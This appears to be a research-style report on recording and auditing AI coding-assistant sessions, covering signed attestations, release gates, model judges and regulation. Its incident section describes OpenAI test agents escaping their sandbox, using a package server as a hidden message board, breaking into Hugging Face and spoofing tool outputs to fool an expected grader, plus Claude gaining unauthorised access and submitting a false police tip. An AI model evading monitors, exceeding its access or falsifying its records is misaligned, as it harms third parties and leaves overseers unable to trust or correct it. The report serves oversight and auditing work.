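Suppose a researcher discovers, six months after the CSV import, that package A steals credentials. The team searches its SBOMs and finds the package in release 1.8.0. The build receipt for that release lists commit 9c41…, but the auditor may not be able to trace that commit to a session, because a build receipt does not record the session and the harness may have saved the session log without a commit ID. The auditor could look for a session with a similar date, but Khan and K S found that related sessions can be more than a week apart.

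### Linking the CSV import by hashes

A hash links records better than a date does because it identifies one exact file or commit. The table adds an invented hash for the session log, b6d2…, to the hashes in the build receipt.

| Link | Record that makes the link | Does a standard format exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Session log b6d2… to commit 9c41… | A signed statement that names both | No, only proposals |
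| Commit 9c41… to artifact 5e1f… | Build receipt | Yes, SLSA |
| Artifact 5e1f… to its SBOM | A signed statement about the artifact, with the SBOM inside | Yes, in-toto with SPDX or CycloneDX |

Attested Delivery's *Research Report* describes a release pipeline that attaches a build receipt, an SBOM, a vulnerability scan, test results and a record of AI authorship to the artifact's hash. The team then moves the same artifact from testing to production, because a rebuilt one might not match the recorded hash.

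The session and the commit are harder to link. The log can't contain the commit's hash until the commit exists, and the commit message can contain the log's hash only if the harness closes the log first. But assistants often make the commit during the session, while the log is still open. A third record can link them if it is signed after both are complete.

A release usually contains many commits, but the build receipt names only the last one. To check the whole release, a program has to look for a record for every commit since the previous release. It can get a reliable list of those commits from Git, because each commit's hash covers the hash of the commit before it.

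### Agentic Process Evidence

In October 2026, Kainan and Hershman proposed Agentic Process Evidence, a format for the missing record. It uses the same signed in-toto statement as a build receipt, but its subject is normally a commit. A program connected to the harness collects the session logs, uploads them to a registry and signs the statement once the commit exists. The statement for the CSV import might contain the following.

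| Field | Example | Required for code changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Commit 9c41… | Yes |
| Session logs | The log's address and its hash, b6d2… | Yes, at least one |
| Harness | Name and version | Yes |
| Models and tools | Names and versions | No |
| Context | Address and hash of the coding guidelines that the assistant received | No |
| Task | The ticket that asked for CSV uploads | No |
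| Owner | ada@example.com | Yes |
| Reviewers | ben@example.com | Only if a developer supervised the work |
| Result and times | Completed, 10:02 to 10:40 | Yes |

A name in the reviewer field may not mean that a second person read the code. In Kainan and Hershman's example of a developer working with an assistant, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. A team that wants somebody else to read the code needs a rule that the two names must differ. It should also compare the reviewer's name with the review history on the site that hosts the project, because the statement contains only the signer's claim.

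The registry stores the logs and the signed statements. It has to return the statement for a given commit, the logs for a given statement, and every session that used a given model, tool or harness. Searching by model would let a team find every recorded change that a compromised model worked on.

A release gate then decides whether the change can go ahead. It checks that the statement is of the right type and that an authorised signer signed it. It compares the statement's subject with the commit due for release, which it gets from the repository and not from the statement. It also downloads each log, recalculates its hash and applies the team's rules.

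The registry in Kainan and Hershman's design resembles the storage that their employer, JFrog, sells. Their paper describes the components but does not report running them, and its sample records are illustrations. Nobody has measured how often such a release gate would block legitimate work, or how many sessions the collecting program would miss.

### OpenFab's approval step

OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, puts more emphasis on human approval. According to the TODO Group, a network of companies' open-source offices, OpenFab turns a plain-language request into a specification with criteria that a program can check. It writes the code, runs the checks and, if they pass, signs a record of how it made the change. A set number of people in a group, such as two out of five, must also approve the change, and their approvals become part of the evidence.

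OpenFab's signed record can travel with the repository, so a customer can check it offline or after the project has moved to another hosting site. This suits open-source projects that don't want to depend on one company's registry. (OpenFab calls the record an AI bill of materials, but it describes how AI helped to write the software, not which models the product contains.)

The automatic checks can miss mistakes because OpenFab writes both the criteria and the code. If both treated commas as the only separator in CSV files, the code would pass the checks but fail on the many European files that use semicolons. The approvers would have to notice the mistake. The TODO Group leaves open how much extra work the process would create for maintainers.

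### Evidence that expires when the code changes

If a colleague edits the copied parser the day after the tests pass, Kainan and Hershman's design requires a separate statement for the new commit. Assay, Tiwari and colleagues' tool for tying claims to hashes of the code, treats an old test result as valid until someone changes code that the result depends on.

Assay divides a project into modules, which are usually folders, and reads the import statements to find out which modules use which. Suppose the CSV service has an upload page that uses the import function, which in turn uses the parser. The login page uses none of these. Assay calculates a hash c from each module's own files, then combines it with the hashes of the modules that it uses:

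k(parser) = H(c(parser))

k(import) = H(c(import) || k(parser))

k(upload) = H(c(upload) || k(import))

k(login) = H(c(login))

Editing the parser changes k(parser), and therefore k(import) and k(upload), so the test results for these three modules are no longer valid. The login page's hash stays the same, so its results remain valid.

Tiwari and colleagues simulated edits to four randomly chosen modules in each of five open-source projects, with 100 trials per project. Assay's rule cancelled an average of 7.9% of the claims in FastAPI and 81.9% in Gin. Tying every claim to the whole project would have cancelled all of them in every trial. The share cancelled depends heavily on how a project is organised. FastAPI has 195 modules, most of them separate examples, while Gin has only seven, so changing four affects most of the project.

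In another test, of 12 scripted scenarios, Assay's release gate let through the three honest developers and blocked all nine attempts to merge with missing, false or rejected evidence. In one attempt, the script broke the code, deleted the test that would have caught the fault and got approval from a careless reviewer. Assay blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. The results are encouraging, but the same people designed the tricks and the defences, and the test didn't use a language model.

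Assay can also treat a test result as valid after it is out of date. For most programming languages, it finds imports by searching for text patterns, which can miss dependencies that the program creates while it runs. Its map covers only the project's own files, so a new version of an external package might not invalidate old test results. Tiwari and colleagues suggest extending the method to lockfiles.

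### Four decisions at the gate

If the team requires process evidence for every commit and forbids assistants from running commands outside the sandbox, the following four cases could arise at the gate.

| Case | Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | The signature is valid, the commit and log match, and the log shows no forbidden action | Release |
| Missing log | The statement is valid, but there is no file at the log's address | Block |
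| Changed log | The log's hash is e194… instead of b6d2… | Block |
| Forbidden action | The signature and hashes match, but the log shows an install command running outside the sandbox | Block, or ask a person to decide |

With only these rules, the gate would release the CSV import even though the assistant's last edit came after the test run. The team would need another rule, such as Assay's, to catch that.

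A log may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a failed upload. If the developer still has the file, uploading it solves the problem, because the hash will match. A changed log is harder to resolve, because the new hash doesn't show whether somebody hid a command or just removed a password.

In the last case, the record is genuine and shows that the assistant broke a rule. A security engineer might examine package A and decide to release the software anyway. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) recommends that such an exception apply to one exact version and expire after a set time.

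Somebody could also change the code between the check and the release. Koch's design therefore repeats the check immediately before the merge or deployment. *LoopSkill* (2026) has a similar safeguard. Every request to move a task forward includes the version of the task's record that the sender expects, and a gateway rejects the request if that version is out of date.

### Why missing evidence must not count as a pass

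If a gate accepted commits without evidence, the easiest way past it would be to delete an incriminating log and its statement. A team could also create such a gate by accident. Kainan and Hershman point out that GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if it reports "skipped" or "neutral". If a team set its evidence check to run only on commits that have a session log, GitHub would skip the check for a commit without a log and allow the merge. The check therefore has to run on every commit and report a failure when it finds no evidence.

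*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a gate that requires separately signed statements from the test system, the code review system and the security scanner before deployment. The gate checks that all three are present before it applies any other rule.

The gate can't distinguish commits that people write without an assistant from commits by an assistant with its logging switched off, because neither has a session log. Developers may falsely declare that they used no AI, so requiring a second reviewer for every commit without a log would be safer, though slower.

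A gate can stop working properly even if nobody changes it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes gates that start rejecting good work, which people will complain about, from gates that keep running but no longer check anything, which people may not notice. For example, a rule that looks for forbidden commands under the tool name "Shell" would find none after an update renamed the tool "Terminal". The paper proposes testing gates repeatedly on a fixed set of cases and predicts that silent failures will be more common, but this experiment has not yet been run.

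### Signing keys and rewritten commits

An assistant that can access the signing key can invent a session log, sign a statement about it and pass every check in the table. Kainan and Hershman therefore keep the key and the stored logs where the assistant's tools can't access them. Assay reads its key from an environment variable or from a file that Git ignores, and an assistant's commands can often read either. Tiwari and colleagues describe a safer arrangement, but Assay does not enforce it.

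Assay also signs and checks entries with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a signature can forge one. This may be acceptable for a release check inside one company, but an outside auditor needs signatures that are made with a private key and checked with a separate public key.

Rebasing breaks the link between a statement and its commit because it changes the commit's hash, and a gate that searches for the new hash will not find the old statement. Kainan and Hershman suggest signing the statement only after the commit reaches the main branch, so that earlier rewriting does not break the link.

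However, a gate that runs before the merge would then have no statement to check. A team that wants to check both before and after the merge needs two statements. Before signing the second, it should compare the merged files with the ones the reviewer approved. If they differ because someone else merged a change in the meantime, the tests need to run again.

### Can another model judge the log?

Many rules only compare fields, so a program can check them and give the same answer every time. For example, it can check whether the model is on the approved list, or whether the owner and reviewer are different people. But no field records whether the assistant kept to its task or followed the company's design guidelines. Kainan and Hershman suggest having another model read the session log and judge such questions.

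Model judges can miss violations that a simple rule would catch. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the full transcripts of more than 2,000 agent runs, along with the code of the rules it was supposed to apply. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a program found by running those rules. When the judge also had the services' own logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The number of violations is small and most tasks were not programming, but there is little reason to ask a model to apply a rule that a program can apply exactly.

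Fixed rules miss some faults too. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested eight rules on simulated customer-service sessions, 300 with inserted faults and 100 without. The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. The table compares the rules with three model judges.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| Medium-sized model, shown only the request and final reply | 61.3% | 33% |
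| The same model, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0% |
| Smaller model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The smaller model's 99% is meaningless because the model flagged everything. The medium-sized model did well when checking each step, but it caught only 18% of the final replies in which the agent invented a promise. Auditors should therefore not rely on such a judge to notice a false closing report.

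As with the detectors of AI-written commits, false alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions contain a fault. The model that saw only the request and reply would flag about 31 of them and 314 clean ones, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. The step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in Mohammadi's test, but the test included only 100 clean runs, so the judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, it would flag about 43 faulty sessions and 34 clean ones.

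Model judges seem to do better on narrow questions about coding sessions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with the majority view of three people on 200 agent runs. The best judge overall, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the people 96.5% of the time on whether the agent had read the right files, and 92.5% on whether it had made unnecessary changes to its environment. Agreement fell to 72% on whether the agent had done what the user asked. Do and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to follow every action through a long log. Even the high figures should be read with some care, because if violations were rare, a judge that never reported one would also agree with people most of the time.

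The length of real sessions could be a serious problem for these judges. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, tested five judges on 5,219 agent runs. JEV, the best judge on average, had an F1 score of 0.85 on runs with five to eight steps and 0.58 on those with more than 16. The longer runs came mostly from a different test collection, which may explain part of the drop. But Khan's 45 coding sessions averaged 457 tool executions each, while the longest run in the test had 112 steps.

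One of the five judges returned a valid verdict for only 58.8% of the runs, so a gate also needs to treat a missing verdict as a failure. A session log can contain web pages that the assistant read, and instructions planted in those pages could influence the judge as well as the assistant.

Given these results, a team should use fixed rules wherever it can and use model judges to choose sessions for a person to read. A clean verdict from a model is not enough on its own to justify a release.

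### Summary attestations

A customer may want to know that the CSV service passed these checks but have no right to read the session logs. The company can instead provide a summary attestation, which is a signed statement of which checks were run on which artifact or commit, under which policy, and with what result. The customer can verify one signature, and the prompts and secrets stay inside the company.

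SLSA already has a format for summarising checks on build and source records. For session logs, Kainan and Hershman propose a second signed statement, "alignment evidence", that lists the logs, the policies, the version of the judge and the result for each policy. Koch's version, a gate receipt, also records rejected and out-of-date evidence, any exceptions and the reasons for the decision. These details would be more useful to an auditor than "passed" alone, but Koch has not shown that the design works in production.

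The customer has to trust whoever ran the checks, and a "passed" result means little without the policy the checks applied. Koch adds that each kind of evidence can support only certain claims. A unit test cannot show that a person approved the change, and an SBOM cannot show that the software meets its requirements. If one test passes and another fails for the same claim, the summary must not count the claim as proven.

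A summary can also become misleading over time. If package A is later found to be malicious, last spring's summary will still list the release as passed. The team will need the original logs to investigate, so having a summary is a poor reason to delete them.

### Storage, false alarms and routine approval

People's time costs much more than storage or, on short runs, model judges. At the rate of Khan's logs, 100 developers would produce less than 8 GB in five months, which is cheap to store. Protecting the secrets in those logs will probably cost more than storing them. In Wang and Gao's test, model judges cost between $0.0002 and $0.015 per verdict on short runs.

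A strict gate can waste time on trivial errors. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 people prepared evidence packages for 45 contributions with help from AI agents. All the packages stated the essential facts correctly, but four failed a strict check of their structure, so a gate using that check would have blocked about one honest contribution in eleven.

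Good packages may save reviewers some work. In a separate test, 15 reviewers identified a contribution's risk category correctly in 37 of 38 cases with the packages and in 15 of 37 without them. The packages are supposed to include the project's risk information, so the test shows that reviewers could find it quickly, but not that they would find more faults in the code.

People asked to approve every change are likely to approve without thinking. Assay requires human approval only for changes that could affect a large or risky part of the project. In FastAPI, this applies to 8 of the 195 modules (4%). However, one of the eight is the central package, which had more recent commits than any other module, so people would have to approve far more than 4% of the changes. In Gin, the rule covers four of the seven modules, so approval could easily become routine.

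## What have investigators been able to reconstruct after incidents?

Many of the tests described so far used faults that the researchers had planted. Several incidents in 2026 were a harder test of similar records, because nobody knew in advance what had happened. The incidents took place while AI companies were testing their own models, not in customers' software projects, but the investigators had to work from session logs (which they call transcripts), security alerts and other systems' records, much as an auditor of the CSV import would.

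### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI intended its AI agents to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the 898. Agents exchanged messages through the internal server that supplied their software packages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in these messages were among those 198. They also used the server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

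Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems. Staff investigated and found that the agents had used an outside storage account, which contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The companies connected the activity at OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face only by comparing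 the evidence each held.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that when the tests restarted, its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

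Hugging Face also published details sooner than OpenAI. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions and later corrected its description of how long the attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. At the end of July, OpenAI's latest update consisted of seven bullet points, Forlini (2026) complained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after it admitted responsibility.

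### Were the transcripts complete?

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, they picked random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and concluded that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity.

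For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for the message board's location. Some were already in the first set, so the investigators had about 1,300 in total. They drew another 100 random messages and had an AI model search for their origins. It found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more, leaving one unexplained. METR concludes that the agents in the collection produced well over 95% of the board's messages, but the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity. Some transcripts ended too early, and others lost a section when an agent's container restarted.

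This is a good method for auditors to copy because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An auditor of a coding assistant could take 100 random requests from a package registry's log and look for the tool call behind each one. But the method cannot find activity that is missing from both records. Agents also communicated outside the main message board, and the text search would have missed any agent that communicated only in those other places. The investigators' other searches suggested that this was a small part of the total.

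The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the entries between two such moments evenly. If entry 100 came at 10:00 and entry 160 at 11:00, entry 130 would get the time 10:30. The estimate can be badly wrong if one of those entries was a command that ran for half an hour. The investigators checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found it accurate in most cases, but a timestamp on every tool call would have made the estimates unnecessary.

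### Commands that never ran

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, in which the agent had falsified the recorded command or its output. The agents had gained control of part of the software that ran their commands. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run in its place.

All the spoofing the investigators found consisted of small, obvious tests. They think the true share of transcripts with spoofing is somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they knew about. More careful spoofing would also be harder to find. The agents wrote in their reasoning that they expected an automatic grader to read the transcripts and wanted to deceive it, but OpenAI did not use such a grader.

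OpenAI describes the same behaviour more reassuringly, saying that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR, however, says that the spoofing altered outputs in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs from those transcripts, or if OpenAI means only that no agent rewrote earlier entries. The investigators found no successful rewriting either, although many agents tried.

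Neither a hash chain nor a signature would have exposed the spoofed calls, because the output was already false when it reached the transcript. A recorder in the same virtual machine might not have helped either, since the agents had broken out of their containers into the surrounding machine. The incident also shows the danger of keeping evidence on a server that agents use. The compromised package server was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself, and Kainan and Hershman of JFrog propose keeping session logs in a registry. By 19 July the agents could delete messages from OpenAI's server, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until the next day. The investigators think significant deletions are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

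### What the investigators learned, and from whom

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It also made serious mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Its first search for deception did not find the spoofed tool calls.

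GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis also called for caution because the same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have caught a lie.

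Even so, the main events are fairly clear. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Several agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. The search found at most six that considered alerting a person, and none did, so OpenAI would have learned nothing by waiting for the agents to report the problem.

The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to know how the grader worked, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the grader and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check those labels carefully,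 and the motives often overlapped.

The investigators do not know why many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new package server and cleared the old message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage. They also could not study the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI had limited the investigation to events up to 13 July.

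### Anthropic finds two incidents late

In July 2026, without any outside alert, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

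The search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting files for METR, and they contained evidence of a fourth incident, from January. That evidence had existed for about seven months, but Anthropic had not looked at it because the company was wrong about which tests had internet access.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This result is encouraging, but four incidents are far too few to estimate how many others the search missed.

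A search for serious break-ins may also miss smaller problems. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, so finding and reporting the tip took 81 days in total.

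The police had not known about the tip. Once they knew what to look for, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The 81-day delay therefore seems to have done little practical harm. But if an investigator had acted on the tip, that would have been long enough to waste a lot of work or draw suspicion to an innocent person.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or reached data that should have required a token or payment. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and that it has notified each government agency involved. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their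 systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot check most of the cases. The Philadelphia tip is an exception because the police published their own account.

### Where the time went

The table treats the misuse of OpenAI's package server before July as a separate case, because OpenAI's response to it was so different.

| Incident | Useful records | Who noticed | Delay | What remains uncertain |
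|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of OpenAI's package server | Messages on the server, security alerts | OpenAI staff and monitoring tools | About eight weeks from the first message to the server's shutdown | Most of what the agents did before July, for outside investigators |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Transcripts, message board, Hugging Face's records | Hugging Face | Nine days from the break-in until OpenAI connected it to its agents | Whether any careful spoofing escaped notice |
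| Claude's unauthorised access in January | Transcripts | Anthropic, while collecting files for METR | About seven months | Whether the wider search missed other cases |
| False police tip | Anthropic's test records, the website's tip records | Anthropic | 81 days until the police knew | How long the tip went unnoticed at Anthropic |

Poor recording caused some of the uncertainty about the Hugging Face attack, including the missing times, the lost stretches of activity and the spoofed outputs, but it did not cause the longest delays. Nobody was reading the existing logs, so better logs would not have revealed the January incident sooner.

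OpenAI also had transcripts of the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. Afterwards, it ran an automatic reviewer from its coding product on some of them and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI calls this experiment preliminary. Because the transcripts were already known to be bad, the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary tests.

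On 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff did look, and they correctly identified the test and the message board. But they did not understand that the agents' cooperation made the test dangerous. More data would probably not have changed their advice, though a rule requiring the test to stop after any unapproved communication between agents might have.

Companies also have a separate duty to tell the people affected, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's records on this differ. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it connected the incidents and told the public the next day, but it had taken much longer to discover that anyone needed to be informed. The Philadelphia police had no reason to search their spam for a message from an AI, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them about it.

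### What disclosed incidents leave out

These cases cannot show how often AI agents misbehave, because they exclude incidents that nobody detected. The Hugging Face attack was unusually easy to notice because it involved hundreds of agents and the victim was a technology company that could investigate a break-in. An outsider discovered the TanStack compromise. A single agent that changed one file in a small company's project might go unnoticed.

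Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by its 481 million transcripts would give a rate that means very little. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude probably had no opportunity to cause that kind of incident in them. The search also left out less serious cases.

No one can rank companies by how many incidents they disclose, because a company that searches harder will find more. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

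Most of what is known also comes from the companies themselves. Even METR's independent investigation depended on OpenAI, which set the dates, agreed on the questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment apart from the free credits, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some of its editing decisions. Hugging Face's records and the police website's tip file are valuable partly because neither AI company controlled them.

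The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four break-ins also happened in tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and harness from its coding product. An assistant adding a CSV import is therefore much less likely to behave like this. Its typical failures are much less dramatic, such as the unchecked edits that Khan and K S counted, and no company would publish an incident report about them.

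## What do laws and safety assessors accept as evidence?

As of December 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's AI Act and US federal purchasing guidance do not require companies to keep logs of their coding assistants' sessions. They call for other records, and some of those duties have not taken effect yet.

| Rule | Evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Notices of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Binding since 11 September 2026 |
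| Cyber Resilience Act: product requirements | SBOM, risk assessment, test reports | Binding from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: logging | Automatic logs from high-risk AI systems in operation | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US federal purchasing | A supplier's declaration or an SBOM, if an agency asks | Optional since 23 January 2026 |
| US minimum elements for SBOMs | A fuller SBOM than the 2021 list called for | Guidance since 29 July 2026 |

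### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include programs as well as devices. The official text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident.

Suppose the team sells release 1.8.0 to customers in the EU and then discovers that package A steals credentials. This would probably count as a severe incident, because the definition includes anything that could introduce malicious code into a product or a user's systems. The team would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of the discovery, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience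 Act* page explains that manufacturers report only once, through a single EU platform. They must also inform the affected users.

The final report on an incident must include the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it. A session log could help the team find out why the assistant installed package A, but the Act does not require one.

The reporting duties also apply to products sold before the rest of the Act takes effect. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that these duties continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, although manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

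Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, the date Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave in September. From then on, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". An SBOM for the CSV import could list package A, leave out the four packages it needs, and still meet this minimum. Manufacturers can keep the SBOM private, but the authorities can ask for it if they need it to check compliance.

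A manufacturer has to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after the product goes on sale. The Act sets no such period for session logs, so the team could delete the log of the CSV import after a month and keep the SBOM for ten years.

The technical documentation must also describe how the manufacturer produces and monitors the product, so a company could explain there how it uses coding assistants. It could also choose a form of assessment in which a notified body, an independent assessor, approves its whole quality system and audits it regularly. If that system included a rule to save every session log, the company's own rule would oblige it to keep the logs, and the assessor could check that it did.

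### US guidance on purchasing and SBOMs

The US government recently relaxed its demands. Federal agencies previously had to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using certain software, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. The self-attestation was a company's own declaration on a standard form, unlike the machine-readable attestations that build systems sign.

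On 23 January 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the policy. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) criticises the policy's "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Each agency now decides what evidence it needs. It may still ask for the form, or require a supplier by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. If such a contract covers a cloud service, OMB tells the agency to ask for an SBOM of the software running in production. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware.

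In July, the cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations published the final version of their new list of what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces the 2021 list but creates no new requirements, so suppliers have to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

In its guidance, CISA goes further than the EU's minimum by asking for every component, including the packages that other packages need. CISA wants customers to be able to rule out a new vulnerability if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component. If the CSV service's SBOM met only the EU's minimum, a customer who searched it for one of the four extra packages could wrongly conclude that the service was safe.

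If an SBOM author knows where copied code such as the 60-line parser came from, CISA also suggests listing it as a dependency, as if the project had made its own named copy of the library.

### The AI Act's logging rule has not started

The logging rule in the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, which must be able to record events automatically while they operate. The rule was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

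Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

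A coding assistant is not a high-risk system just because it writes software. If a company uses one to write a program that ranks job applicants, which is one of the sensitive uses, the program will have to log its own operation from December 2027. This logging requirement will not cover the session in which the assistant wrote the program.

### AI-assisted software under nuclear quality rules

Some industries already have much stricter rules for software, written with human programmers in mind. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) tried to apply one such set of rules, the nuclear industry's quality standard NQA-1, to coding assistants. They work at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, which develops TMAP8, an open-source program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel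 for fusion reactors, moves through materials. TMAP8 follows NQA-1, although fusion software does not have to.

The researchers used AI assistants to add two test cases that compare TMAP8's results with published laboratory measurements. Claude Code worked on the first case, which already had a published mathematical model, and Codex worked on the second, which did not.

The team saved the assistants' session logs as machine-readable files and linked them to the code changes. Its rules also require every commit to record how much AI was involved and to reference a task-tracker entry that explains the purpose of the change.

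NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify the work, and the laboratory's plan requires an independent human reviewer. Another AI system cannot replace that reviewer. Bhave and colleagues treat the person directing the assistant as the author, so that person cannot verify the result either. This is stricter than Kainan and Hershman's example of a supervised session, where one person is both owner and reviewer.

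The rules also call for a log that people can read easily. AI-written summaries shortened or obscured how the assistant had made its decisions, though Bhave and colleagues do not say how often this happened or show what the summaries left out. They suggest telling the assistant to preserve the important decisions and prompts, but they also found that assistants overlooked written instructions during long sessions. A reviewer should therefore be able to open the original log as well.

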